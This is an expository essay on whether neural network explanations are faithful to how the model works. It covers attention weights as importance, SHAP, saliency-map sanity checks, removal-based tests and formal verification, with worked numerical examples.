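# Building faithfulness into a neural network or testing for it afterwards

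## What a faithful explanation is and the two ways to get one

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called parameters or weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the outputs fit a collection of examples. Large networks have millions or billions of parameters, and nobody writes down the rule they jointly implement. Researchers in explainable AI, also called interpretability, try to recover all or part of that rule in terms a person can follow. The result may be a heat map over a photograph, a list of the words in a text that most influenced the output, or a diagram of the parts of the network that perform some task.

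An explanation of a model's output is faithful if it accurately describes how the model reached that output, and plausible if people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complained that researchers often confused the two. Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024), in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, give two extreme cases that illustrate the difference. A printout of every weight in the network is perfectly faithful but convinces nobody. An explanation produced by asking people which words they would have relied on, then presenting their answer as the model's, is perfectly plausible but has nothing to do with the model.

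Ordinary cases are harder to spot. In a well-known experiment, researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier answered "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like. Someone who saw it get most pictures right might say that it recognises the muzzle and the eyes. This explanation is plausible, because a person would do it that way, but it is false. The researchers showed ten predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue. After the students saw which parts of the images drove the predictions, three trusted it and 25 mentioned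 snow.

In some settings the difference matters legally. A US lender that rejects an applicant must state its principal reasons. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) interprets the rules as requiring reasons that match the real basis of the model's decision, so a merely convincing list would not be enough.

### Evidence, interpretation and two strategies

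Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine*, proposed a vocabulary that separates what comes out of a model from what people make of it. They describe a model M as a chain of N transformation steps, each of which turns one set of features into the next. In a neural network a step can be a layer. At every step there are many functions that the model could learn (a finite number, since computers store numbers with finite precision), and training picks one of them. The trained model is the composition

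f = f_N ∘ … ∘ f₂ ∘ f₁

so that f₁ acts on the input, f₂ on the result of f₁, and so on up to the prediction.

A network can use different features to reach the same output. If it separates pictures of zebras from pictures of salmon, it may have learned stripes and gills or savanna and river, and we can't tell which from its correct answers.

An explanation starts from evidence, which is any objective information taken from the model M, such as its parameters or its gradients, which measure how much the output changes when an input changes slightly. Evidence has no meaning of its own, and an interpretation g is a hypothesis that gives it one. An explanation of a prediction ŷ for an input x is the result of applying that hypothesis to the evidence e, written E = g(e, x, ŷ, M). Rizzo's 2026 doctoral thesis, *Reconciling Theory and Practice in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, which extends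 the framework, gives the example of a regression model with a large positive coefficient on age. The coefficient is evidence, while "Age substantially influences the outcome" is an interpretation, and only the interpretation can be unfaithful.

Rizzo and colleagues describe two ways to get a faithful explanation. The structural strategy fixes the interpretation first and then constrains the transformation steps, which narrows the range of functions the model can learn. If the interpretation is true of every function in that range, it is true of whichever one the model learns, and nobody has to inspect the result. The model may be less accurate, though, because the function the task needs might lie outside the range.

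The trial-and-error strategy does not change how the model is trained. One takes the finished model, proposes an interpretation of some evidence and checks it, either by formal proof or by what Rizzo and colleagues call "requirements-based testing using proxy tasks". They call this strategy "naive" without elaborating. The word fits in at least one respect, because a failed interpretation gives little guidance on which one to try next.

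These are two ways of working, not two kinds of model. Rizzo and colleagues argue that every model is explainable to some degree, along a gradient with no clear threshold, and that even a linear regression can be nearly a black box to someone without the training to read it. They therefore reject the division, often made in textbooks, between simple models that are interpretable in themselves and black boxes that need a separate explanation.

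### Scoring an explanation

Faithfulness in this framework is a matter of degree, and Rizzo and colleagues suggest one way to add it up. Each step i that the evidence touches gets two numbers. The explanatory potential εᵢ is the extent to which the evidence bears on that step. The faithfulness φᵢ is how accurately the interpretation describes the function that the model learned there. The explanation as a whole then scores

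Φ = Σ εᵢ φᵢ

with the sum running over the steps involved.

An attention layer in a text classifier forms a weighted average of the network's internal representations of the words. For attention weights, the framework sets the potential, ε, equal to the layer's share of the model's parameters, so a layer with 1 million of the model's 10 million parameters has an ε of 0.1. The usual interpretation is that heavily weighted words matter most to the output. Researchers dispute how high a φ this interpretation deserves, but if it is 0.3, the layer adds 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. In a linear regression, the prediction is β₀ + Σ βᵢxᵢ, and the coefficients are the whole model, so ε is 1. If the features are on a common scale, reading each coefficient as the weight of its feature describes the computation exactly, so φ is also 1 and the explanation scores 1 × 1 = 1.

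Both numbers in the attention example are less reliable than they look. The 0.1 is the attention layer's share of the parameters, whereas the framework defines potential as influence on the causal chain. If later layers ignored the attention layer's output, its potential would still be 0.1. A single parameter that switched the network between two modes could determine every prediction, yet its potential would be one ten-millionth. The unit also changes from method to method. For SHAP, which gives each input feature a share of the credit for a prediction, the 2022 paper defines potential as the share of possible nearby inputs that the method has tried, and says there may be infinitely many such inputs. If there are, any finite number of trials would have a potential of zero, and since the framework requires a potential above zero, no SHAP explanation could count as faithful. Rizzo's thesis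 counts subsets of features instead, which avoids the infinity, but it still makes no sense to add the result to a share of parameters.

The 0.3 is made up. Rizzo and colleagues give no procedure for finding φ and expect different kinds of explanation to need different measures. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) offers a more definite proposal. It distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where they also go through the same steps. An explanation is faithful in the second sense to the extent that the intermediate values it predicts at each layer match the model's own, over a given distribution of inputs. This match could be turned into a number, but only for an explanation detailed enough to run as a program, which a heat map is not.

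### The dispute over models built to be understood

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known case for building the explanation into the model. Rudin uses "explanation" of a black box to mean a second, simpler model that imitates the first. A perfect imitation would be the same as the original model and make the original unnecessary, so the imitation must be wrong in some cases. If it agrees with the black box 90% of the time, it is wrong in one case out of ten, and a user who cannot tell which cases those are has no good reason to trust the explanation in any case.

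Even an imitation that agrees closely with the original model may not explain how that model works. Most models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again depend on age and criminal history and do not use race. Both features correlate with race in the data, so an imitation that used race instead could reproduce most of the predictions. In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's terms, it would have high behavioural faithfulness but lack explanatory faithfulness.

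Rudin also denies that interpretable models must be less accurate, at least for tables of meaningful features. COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use for bail and parole decisions, uses more than 130 factors. A three-rule model that uses only age and the number of past crimes predicts re-arrest equally well. For images, where deep learning has brought large gains and interpretability is harder to define, Rudin claims only that designers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy.

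The point about imperfect imitation is sound, but only for explanations meant to stand in for the whole model. A narrower statement can be exactly true. For example, "No change to these pixels within this range alters the prediction" may hold without exception, even though it leaves out nearly everything about the network.

Jacovi and Goldberg reply to Rudin that "inherently interpretable" is a claim to be tested, and that models with this label should face the same tests as explanations made afterwards. Their example is attention, which many researchers considered inherently interpretable until experiments cast doubt on it. They agree with Rudin that an interpretation simplifies the model and therefore departs from it on some inputs, but they draw a different conclusion. Because researchers can nearly always find a counterexample, they think it is unproductive to keep showing that individual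 methods are not strictly faithful. They want researchers to measure how faithful an explanation is for a particular model and task, or for a particular region of inputs.

In *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) judged that neither designing interpretable networks nor explaining networks after training had reliably produced faithful explanations. Designers of interpretable networks usually constrain only part of the network. A modular network may answer a question by running a readable program such as "find, filter, take the largest number", but each module is itself an opaque network, with little guarantee that it does what its name suggests. Researchers who explain networks after training kept proposing importance scores for inputs and then debunking them. Probing, which trains a small classifier to read grammatical properties off a network's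 internal states, came into doubt when untrained networks gave equally good results. Madsen and colleagues saw more promise in other approaches, including training models so that the faithfulness of their explanations can be measured.

They base their verdict on the track record of after-the-fact methods, and they grant that nobody can prove a good one will never appear. Their objection to partly constrained networks seems to me more useful for anyone building faithfulness into a network, because it shows that the guarantee covers only the constrained steps.

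Later work on built-in faithfulness has tried to define it more precisely. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines a faithful attribution, meaning a set of relevance scores, by two conditions that a designer can train for. First, the scores must predict the effects of interventions on the model within a set tolerance. Second, the interventions must be of a kind used in training, so that the model's response is not an artefact of unfamiliar inputs.

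### What a test can establish, and what a proof can

A requirements-based test starts from a property that any faithful explanation should have and looks for a violation, which would show that the explanation is unfaithful. For example, replacing a model's weights with random numbers changes its predictions, so an explanation that stays the same cannot have described how the model made them. Lyu and colleagues stress that such properties are necessary but not sufficient, so passing even many tests only raises confidence in an explanation. Researchers also disagree about which properties to require. Some require identical explanations for any two models that give the same output on every input. Lyu and colleagues object that two sorting algorithms can return the same list by entirely different steps, and a faithful explanation should reflect that difference.

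User studies cannot establish whether an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with these highlights because the sensible-looking ones would accompany correct answers, but the highlights would reveal nothing about how the model works.

Tests can also contradict one another. Two common ones apply to a rationale R, a set of words offered as the reason for a prediction. Let s(x) be the probability that the model gives its predicted class for the text x. Then

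sufficiency = s(x) − s(only the words in R)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without the words in R)

and a faithful rationale should have a low sufficiency score and a high comprehensiveness score. Suppose that s(x) is 0.9. Word A on its own gives 0.9, and the text without A gives 0.8. Word B on its own gives 0.6, and the text without B gives 0.3. A scores 0 on sufficiency against 0.3 for B, so A is the better rationale. On comprehensiveness A scores 0.1 against 0.6, so B is. Shanklin and colleagues prove that these two measures, and a third that compares predicted with observed changes in the output, can each rank a pair of explanations in the opposite order from the others. They conclude that the general idea of faithfulness leaves some choices open, and that whoever runs the test has to justify those choices by the use at hand.

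A formal proof covers every input in a stated set, including untested ones. People can write one by hand or use a neural network verifier, a program that takes a network, a region of inputs and a condition on the outputs. The verifier proves that the condition holds throughout the region, finds an input that breaks it, or runs out of time without an answer. A typical use is to check whether changing each pixel of a picture by at most 1/255 can alter the predicted class. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on 13 such tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, calculates bounds on the values that each layer can take across the region. When the bounds are too loose to decide, it splits the problem into smaller cases.

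One of the competition's benchmarks comes close to checking an explanation. It pairs a network that controls a taxiing aircraft with a set of linear models, each approximating the network in one region. The verifier must prove that the network's output always stays within a stated margin of the linear model's. A proof would answer part of Rudin's complaint, since users would know how large the error could be. It would not rule out the case of the imitation built on race, because it covers only outputs. A verifier can support a claim about how the network reaches its output only if someone expresses that claim as a condition the program can check, and proving the condition doesn't support the claim if the condition is badly chosen.

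Network size is the other limit. The competition's benchmarks include an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but the two transformers (the architecture behind today's language models) in its vision benchmark have only two and three layers. Their designers made them shallow and narrow so that verifiers might be able to handle them. Rounding is a further problem, because many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, while a computer running the network rounds them.

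In 2022 Rizzo and colleagues wrote that tests of faithfulness had begun to appear but that the literature still lacked formal proofs. Rizzo's 2026 thesis repeats the sentence almost word for word. By then researchers had published proofs about particular networks, including one that derives a small transformer's accuracy from an account of how it works. Whether the sentence was still true therefore depends on what counts as a proof of faithfulness.

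## Attention weights read as importance

In the late 2010s, researchers often displayed a text classifier's attention weights as a heat map over the text and treated the brightest words as the most important. In 2019, three pairs of researchers tested that interpretation and reached different conclusions.

The classifiers they tested had three parts. An encoder turns each word of the text into a vector hₜ, which is a list of numbers. The attention layer gives each vector a weight αₜ, with all the weights positive and adding up to 1, and forms the weighted sum

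h = Σ αₜ hₜ

A final layer computes the prediction from h alone.

Suppose the text is "truly awful film" and each vector is a single number, negative for a bad review and positive for a good one. The encoder gives 0.5, −3 and 0, and the weights are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The sum is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.7 × (−3) + 0.1 × 0 = −2, which the final layer turns into a 12% probability that the review is positive. Here the usual interpretation is correct, because "awful" has the largest weight and matters most. Swapping the weights of "awful" and "film" would change the sum to −0.2 and raise the probability to 45%.

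Anyone can check this sum, but it adds up vectors rather than words. Most encoders of the time were recurrent networks that read the text in both directions, so the vector at each position could depend on every word. Suppose such an encoder spreads the negative sentiment across the whole text, so that all three positions score −2. The weights 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 still produce −2, but so would any other weights that add up to 1. The heat map would look the same as before, with "awful" highlighted, even though the weights no longer affect the result.

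### Agreement with gradients, and other weights for the same output

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, set two requirements for attention to count as an explanation. Attention should rank words in roughly the same order as other measures of importance, and different attention weights should lead to different predictions. They tested both on seven binary classification datasets, including film reviews, news and hospital discharge summaries, and on question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

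To test the first requirement, Jain and Wallace ranked the words of each text by attention weight, by gradient, and by how much the output changed when they left the word out. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. With a recurrent encoder, which mixes information between words, the average τ between attention and gradients was about 0.44 on IMDb film reviews. On newsgroup posts about hockey or baseball, it was 0.07 for one class and 0.21 for the other. When they switched to an encoder that handles each word separately, τ rose to about 0.67 on IMDb and to 0.79 and 0.75 on the newsgroup classes.

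A faithful explanation could fail this requirement. The gradients might measure importance less accurately than the attention weights do, and Jain and Wallace say they do not treat the gradients as ground truth. Both rankings might also be right, since the gradients are for the words that enter the encoder and the attention weights are for the vectors that leave it. It is also unclear how high τ should be, which Jain and Wallace call a subjective question.

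To test the second requirement, Jain and Wallace kept the trained network and its vectors fixed and changed only the attention weights. First they shuffled the weights for each text 100 times. Then they searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that moved the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). One negative review contained the words "what a waste of time", and the network had put most weight on "waste". The search found weights that favoured "was", with the prediction still at 0.01. Shuffling the weights for that review changed the output by a median of 0.006. In every dataset, very different weights gave nearly the same output for many texts. The main exception was discharge summaries that the network classed as showing diabetes, where changing the weights did change the prediction. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few words were near-certain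 signs of the diagnosis.

This requirement can also reject a true explanation. Suppose a review contains two negative words, either of which would be enough for a negative verdict. If the network put its weight on one of them, it relied on that word, even though putting the weight on the other would have given the same answer. Jain and Wallace would want the model to highlight both words, but they accept that some people would settle for one sufficient reason. The test cannot distinguish this case from one in which the encoder has put the verdict into every word's representation, so that the weights make no difference.

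In their preprint, Jain and Wallace wrote that if other attention weights gave the same output, it was hard to call the original weights a meaningful explanation. In the final version, they said only that the original weights are not a unique explanation, although they kept the word "meaningful" in the abstract.

### Removing the heaviest weights

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, asked only whether attention identifies the important vectors among those it adds up, a weaker requirement than identifying important words. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1 and ran the final layer again. Without rescaling, the sum would have shrunk towards zero, and the final layer had not been trained on such inputs. They used four datasets with five or ten classes each: Yahoo Answers questions sorted by topic, and IMDb, Amazon and Yelp reviews sorted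 by rating.

Serrano and Smith first tested models that attend to whole sentences, removing one sentence at a time. Removing the most attended sentence usually changed the output more than removing a random one. But in 84% to 90% of texts, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the predicted class. Serrano and Smith attributed this partly to repetition, since a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences.

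They then removed items in order of attention weight, highest first, until the predicted class changed, and counted the removals. They did the same with other rankings, including one based only on the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight. Ranking by attention took fewer removals than a random order. But in each of the 16 models whose encoder mixes information between words, the texts where the gradient ranking took fewer removals than attention outnumbered the texts where it took more by at least 1.6 to 1.

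Under this test, the top-ranked items should be the smallest set whose removal changes the decision. A faithful ranking could fail, because an item can have a strong influence against the predicted class. In a review of "a charming cast in a dreadful film", for example, the network may give "charming" a large weight and still predict a bad rating. Removing that word would strengthen the prediction. Serrano and Smith acknowledge that they measured importance only for the predicted class. Their comparison still counts against using attention to rank the reasons for a decision, because a better ranking could be obtained from the same network.

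The most useful result for network designers came from models without an encoder, where each vector depends on a single word. In these models the class changed after far fewer removals, and attention did about as well as gradients or better. But among models with a single attention layer over words, accuracy was 3.2 to 6.4 percentage points lower without an encoder than with a recurrent one. This is a small example of the structural strategy, which makes the interpretation more accurate by limiting what the network can do.

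### Changing the whole network instead of its weights

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted that attention and gradients correlate weakly. They objected to Jain and Wallace's search for alternative weights, which cut the weights off from the part of the network that computes them and chose new ones separately for each text. An IMDb review averages 179 words, so about 179 weights feed a single output number, and unsurprisingly many combinations give the same result. Jain and Wallace had conceded that a trained attention layer might be unlikely to produce the weights they found.

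Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests, using recurrent classifiers and six of the two-class datasets. In the simplest, they trained a second version of each classifier with every attention weight fixed at the same value. They compared F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and reach 1 for a perfect classifier. The scores were 0.775 with learned weights and 0.706 with equal weights on the diabetes task, 0.902 and 0.879 on IMDb, and 0.964 and 0.960 on news articles. Reasoning that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it", they dropped the two news datasets from the later tests.

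The reasoning is sensible for choosing datasets but weak as a test of faithfulness. It requires a network with attention to be more accurate than a separately trained network without it. But a network may depend heavily on its learned attention weights even where another network could be just as accurate without them.

They also trained each classifier eight times from different random starting points, to see how much attention varies when nobody is trying to change it. The weights stayed much the same on SST, a dataset of single sentences from film reviews. They varied a great deal for texts without a diabetes diagnosis, so it is less impressive that Jain and Wallace could find very different weights there. Requiring weights to be stable across training runs would be too strict, because two runs can produce networks that work in different ways.

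Next came a fairer way to look for alternative attention. Instead of choosing weights text by text, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete adversarial network a to copy the predictions of an ordinary network b while attending elsewhere. It minimised

TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

where TVD measures the gap between the two predictions, KL the gap between the two sets of attention weights, and λ how much the second gap counts. Such networks exist. On IMDb, one scored 0.906 while its attention weights were on average 0.405 away from the original's, on a scale that runs from 0 to about 0.69. Differences as extreme as those of Jain and Wallace were harder to reach without changing the predictions, except on SST.

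An adversarial network is evidence against the idea that attention is interpretable by design. It has the same architecture as the ordinary network it copies, so the architecture cannot guarantee that attention weights show importance. But the two networks may work differently, so the adversarial one proves nothing about how the ordinary one works.

In the remaining test, Wiegreffe and Pinter moved attention weights into a simpler network that processes each word without seeing its neighbours. They fixed the weights in advance for each text and trained the rest. The F1 scores were:

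| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Ordinary recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial recurrent network | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple network did best with weights from the ordinary recurrent network on every task except anaemia, where the adversarial weights worked equally well. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute the exception to the small number of telltale words in the anaemia records, which limited how far the adversarial weights could differ from the ordinary ones. They conclude that attention weights from ordinary training contain real information about which words matter, and that adversarial weights are not equally good explanations.

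The table supports the first half of that conclusion more firmly than the second. It shows that the weights carry information about which words are useful for the task. Faithfulness concerns which words the recurrent network used, and weights that describe that network accurately might be useless in one that cannot read context. The adversary for IMDb scored 0.905, but the simple network scored only 0.700 when given the adversary's weights, well below its score with equal weights. A recurrent network can evidently classify reviews well while giving high attention to unhelpful words, presumably because its encoder has already moved information between word positions. It remained open whether ordinary networks do the same to a lesser degree, and Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves advised caution to anyone who wanted attention to give the one true explanation.

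### The same tests on video

Rizzo later applied two of these tests to video. The task was to estimate the colour of the light in a video's last frame from that frame and the ones before it, so that software can correct the colours. The networks combined an image encoder with a recurrent network that carries information from frame to frame. Rizzo built nine versions, which used attention, "confidence" or a combination of the two to weight image regions, frames or both. Confidence weights come from an extra channel that the image encoder learns alongside its other features, whereas attention uses a separate module with about three times as many parameters.

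A network passes the WP1 test, named after Wiegreffe and Pinter, if it makes smaller errors with its learned weights than with fixed ones. Rizzo describes the fixed weights as "random uniform", which appears to mean drawn at random. Random weights can worsen predictions, so they make the test easier to pass than the equal weights used in the original. All nine versions passed, and the differences were large and statistically significant.

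WP2 transfers the learned weights to a network without the recurrent part. To pass, this network must make smaller errors with the transferred weights than with its own, and smaller errors than the recurrent network makes with random weights. Three versions passed, all using confidence over image regions. No version with attention alone passed. Rizzo concludes that spatial confidence may be faithful and that attention generally is not, but notes that the experiment covers one task and one dataset.

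The conclusion about attention is stronger than the results support. Attention over image regions helped the simpler network more than that network's own weights did. It failed the test because the recurrent network with random weights did better still, which may only show that recurrence is valuable for this task. For the five versions where borrowed weights did not help, Rizzo infers that the weights play no part in the decision. Yet in WP1, replacing those versions' learned weights had made their errors larger. Both results fit the narrower conclusion that the recurrent network uses its weights, but they are of no special use to a network without its memory.

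### Attention in current language models

The classifiers of 2019 had one or two attention layers on top of an encoder. In a transformer, the attention layers themselves mix information between words. The 3.2-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 has 28 layers with 24 attention heads each, and every head computes its own weights, so one text produces 672 heat maps. After the first layer, the vector at a word's position already contains information from other words, and each later layer mixes it further. As with recurrent encoders, a weight on that position in any later layer is therefore not a weight on that word alone.

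According to *Order in the Court* (2021), some researchers responded to the dispute by modifying the attention mechanism, for instance to concentrate the weights on fewer words. Others considered the size of the vectors as well as their weights, because a large weight on a vector close to zero adds almost nothing to the sum. Still others asked why attention needed to be faithful when separate methods for scoring inputs already existed.

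Some researchers still read attention as importance. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) presents a model that predicts which laws apply to a court case and explains its predictions by the sentences with the highest attention. The paper cites Wiegreffe and Pinter's argument that attention can be an explanation without being the only one, and tests the sentences by removing them to see whether the prediction changes. This test is close to Serrano and Smith's requirement and has the same weakness when a case file repeats information.

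Newer tests give mixed results. *ICE* (2026) scores attention and gradient explanations for seven language models by a win rate, and calls an explanation anti-faithful, meaning actively misleading, if the rate is below 50%. In one set of results for Llama 3.2, attention scored 53.2% on short film reviews and 86.4% on judging whether one sentence follows from another. For the older GPT-2, it ranged from 44.0% on long film reviews to 70.8% on news. The scores also depended on how the researchers removed words from the text. When they deleted words, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, English dataset and explanation method were anti-faithful. Most of these 18 used gradients, which often ranked function words at the start of a sentence highest. Jain and Wallace had criticised attention for disagreeing with gradients, so this result weakens the case for requiring that agreement, at least for current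 models.

Attention can also stay nearly the same while behaviour changes, the reverse of what Jain and Wallace found. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined a language model that had been told not to use a particular word and sometimes used it anyway. When the pull towards the word was strong, the model gave the forbidden word in the instruction an average of 1.1% of its attention when it went on to use the word and 1.2% when it avoided it. The words "Do not" received 0.6% in both cases. These averages cover all heads and layers, so they could hide a few heads that behaved differently. Even so, a heat map of average attention would not have shown which instruction the model was about to break.

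Seven years after the first tests, *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still describes it as contested whether attention weights show importance, and points out that most of the early evidence came from classifiers, not from models that generate text. It adopts a different requirement, that shifting attention inside a model should change the model's behaviour in the predicted direction. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) says verdicts on faithfulness in general vary because the tests make different assumptions. The research on attention supports this, since attention in the same kind of recurrent classifier looked unfaithful when researchers required agreement with gradients or a unique set of weights, and more faithful when they required weights that another network could use.

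None of these tests supplied a better interpretation of attention weights. *Semantic Gravity Wells* calls attention a routing signal, which is closer to the arithmetic, because a weight sets how much of a vector goes into a sum. Judging a word's importance would also require knowing what the vector contains and what the later layers do with it, and the weights don't provide either.

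## Importance scores for inputs: SHAP and saliency maps

Instead of relying on attention, some researchers preferred methods that directly score the inputs of a finished network. These methods follow the trial-and-error strategy, since they don't change how the network trains. They are also popular. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 people who had worked with explanation methods. About 71% had used scores for input features, and between them they named 16 different techniques. Nearly a quarter of the respondents had either assumed faithfulness or not evaluated it.

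### Gradients

An image classifier computes a score S(x) for each class from the pixels x. The gradient ∂S/∂x gives the rate at which the score would change if a single pixel changed slightly, for each pixel in the image. A saliency map displays these rates as a picture, and people usually interpret the brightest pixels as the ones the network relied on.

For a linear model S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂), the model's parameters. A neural network's gradient varies with the input and can miss an important feature. For example, if the score equals the feature x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 beyond that, the gradient at x = 2 is zero, although removing the feature by setting x to 0 would lower the score from 1 to 0.

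Integrated Gradients fixes this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline, such as a black image, to the input, and multiplying by the difference between the two. In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second, so the feature's score is 2 × 0.5 = 1. SmoothGrad averages the maps of several noisy copies of the input. GradCAM takes the gradient at the last layer whose units still correspond to positions in the image, which gives a coarser map. Guided Backpropagation discards negative values as it works back through the layers.

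### Shapley values

SHAP borrows a formula that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Here the features are the members and the network's output is the winnings. In the standard version, which Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026), in *Verified SHAP*, also use, feature i of n receives the score

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

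The sum runs over every set S of other features. The value v(S) is the network's average output when the features in S keep their values and the rest take values from a collection of background examples. The second bracket is the change in average output when feature i is added to S. The first bracket weights that change by the probability that exactly the members of S come before i when features are added one at a time in random order. The score is the average effect of adding feature i over all possible orders.

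Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SHAP in 2017, proved that among explanations that add up one score per feature, only SHAP has all three of the following properties. Local accuracy means that the scores add up to the difference between the output for this input and the average output over the background. Missingness means that an absent feature scores zero. Consistency means that if the model changes so that adding a feature raises the output by at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, that feature's score does not fall. The proof determines the formula for a given v, but not which v to use, and researchers use several.

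Two very small models show how little the properties guarantee about mechanism. Each takes two features that can be 0 or 1. AND outputs 1 only if both features are 1, and OR outputs 1 if at least one is. The input is (1, 1), so both models output 1, and the background contains all four combinations equally often. The average outputs are:

| Features kept at 1 | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1/4 | 3/4 |
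| One | 1/2 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

A feature joins first in half of the orders and second in the other half, so each feature scores

AND: ½ × (1/2 − 1/4) + ½ × (1 − 1/2) = 3/8

OR: ½ × (1 − 3/4) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 1/8

The two scores add up to 3/4 for AND and 1/4 for OR, as local accuracy requires. In both models the two features get equal scores, even though changing either one alone to 0 changes the output of AND but not of OR. The scores for AND are larger only because its average output is further below the final output of 1.

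Even that difference disappears with another common background, a single example in which every feature is 0. Each feature then scores 1/2 in both models, and the outputs and baseline outputs are also identical, although the models work differently. All three properties hold for both models, so proving them does not prove that the scores describe the mechanism.

### Randomising the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They used Inception v3, which classifies photographs, and smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They replaced each network's weights with random numbers layer by layer, from the output back to the input, and compared each new map with the original. One of their measures was Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two maps rank the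 pixels identically and 0 when the rankings are unrelated.

As more of the network was randomized, the maps from plain gradients and GradCAM changed, but those from Guided Backpropagation, alone or combined with GradCAM, stayed the same. These unchanged maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in a picture without using a trained network.

Whether Integrated Gradients maps changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's weights depended on how they compared the maps. When they kept the signs of the scores, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the class, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. When they ignored the signs, the maps stayed similar, and a viewer could still make out the bird in the photograph. Much of this similarity arises because Integrated Gradients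 multiplies gradients by the input. In a picture of a white digit on black, every background pixel is 0, so its score is 0 whatever the weights are, and the outline of the digit appears in the map of any network.

The second experiment in "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network cannot have learned what a 0 looks like, and on new images it does no better than guessing. Its plain gradient maps differed substantially from those of a network trained on the correct labels. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of the digit as evidence for the class, which a person could easily accept as a sensible explanation.

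SHAP does better here. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that maps from DeepLift SHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP for neural networks, change when the network's weights are randomized. But passing this test is weak evidence of faithfulness, because SHAP scores also change from 3/8 for AND to 1/8 for OR without showing which model needs both features.

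A failure can depend on the pictures as well as on the method. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) tested this with images that each contained several objects. Networks of the same design were trained to name different objects, for example one the digit and another the shape. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the object that decided the label, and its maps differed from those of a random network. When a picture contains only one object, a faithful map and a mere outline may look alike. The original result is therefore good reason to distrust these maps on single-object pictures, but it does not prove that the method always ignores what the network has learned.

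### Removing the inputs

The most common tests of importance scores resemble the comprehensiveness measure. Researchers remove the highest-scoring inputs and check that this harms the predictions more than removing inputs at random. But a network trained on whole photographs has not been trained on ones with grey holes where inputs were removed. Its accuracy may fall because it lost the evidence it was using or because it responds badly to an unfamiliar kind of picture.

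In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) used RoBERTa, a language model trained by filling in masked words, to demonstrate the problem. They trained it on classification tasks in the ordinary way, then masked every word of the texts. Only the length of each text remained as a clue, so a sensible classifier should do at least as well as one that always picks the most frequent class, but these models did worse. Some of the drop in performance in a removal test can therefore come from the masks themselves rather than the loss of important words.

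*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker et al., 2018) tried to solve this with a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". The researchers removed the highest-scoring share of the inputs, trained a new network on the altered data and measured its accuracy, repeating the training five times for each method and each share. Because the new network was trained on data with inputs missing, a loss of accuracy should reflect lost information. The test worked as intended on artificial data, where accuracy held steady until 75% of the inputs had been removed and the removals reached the informative features.

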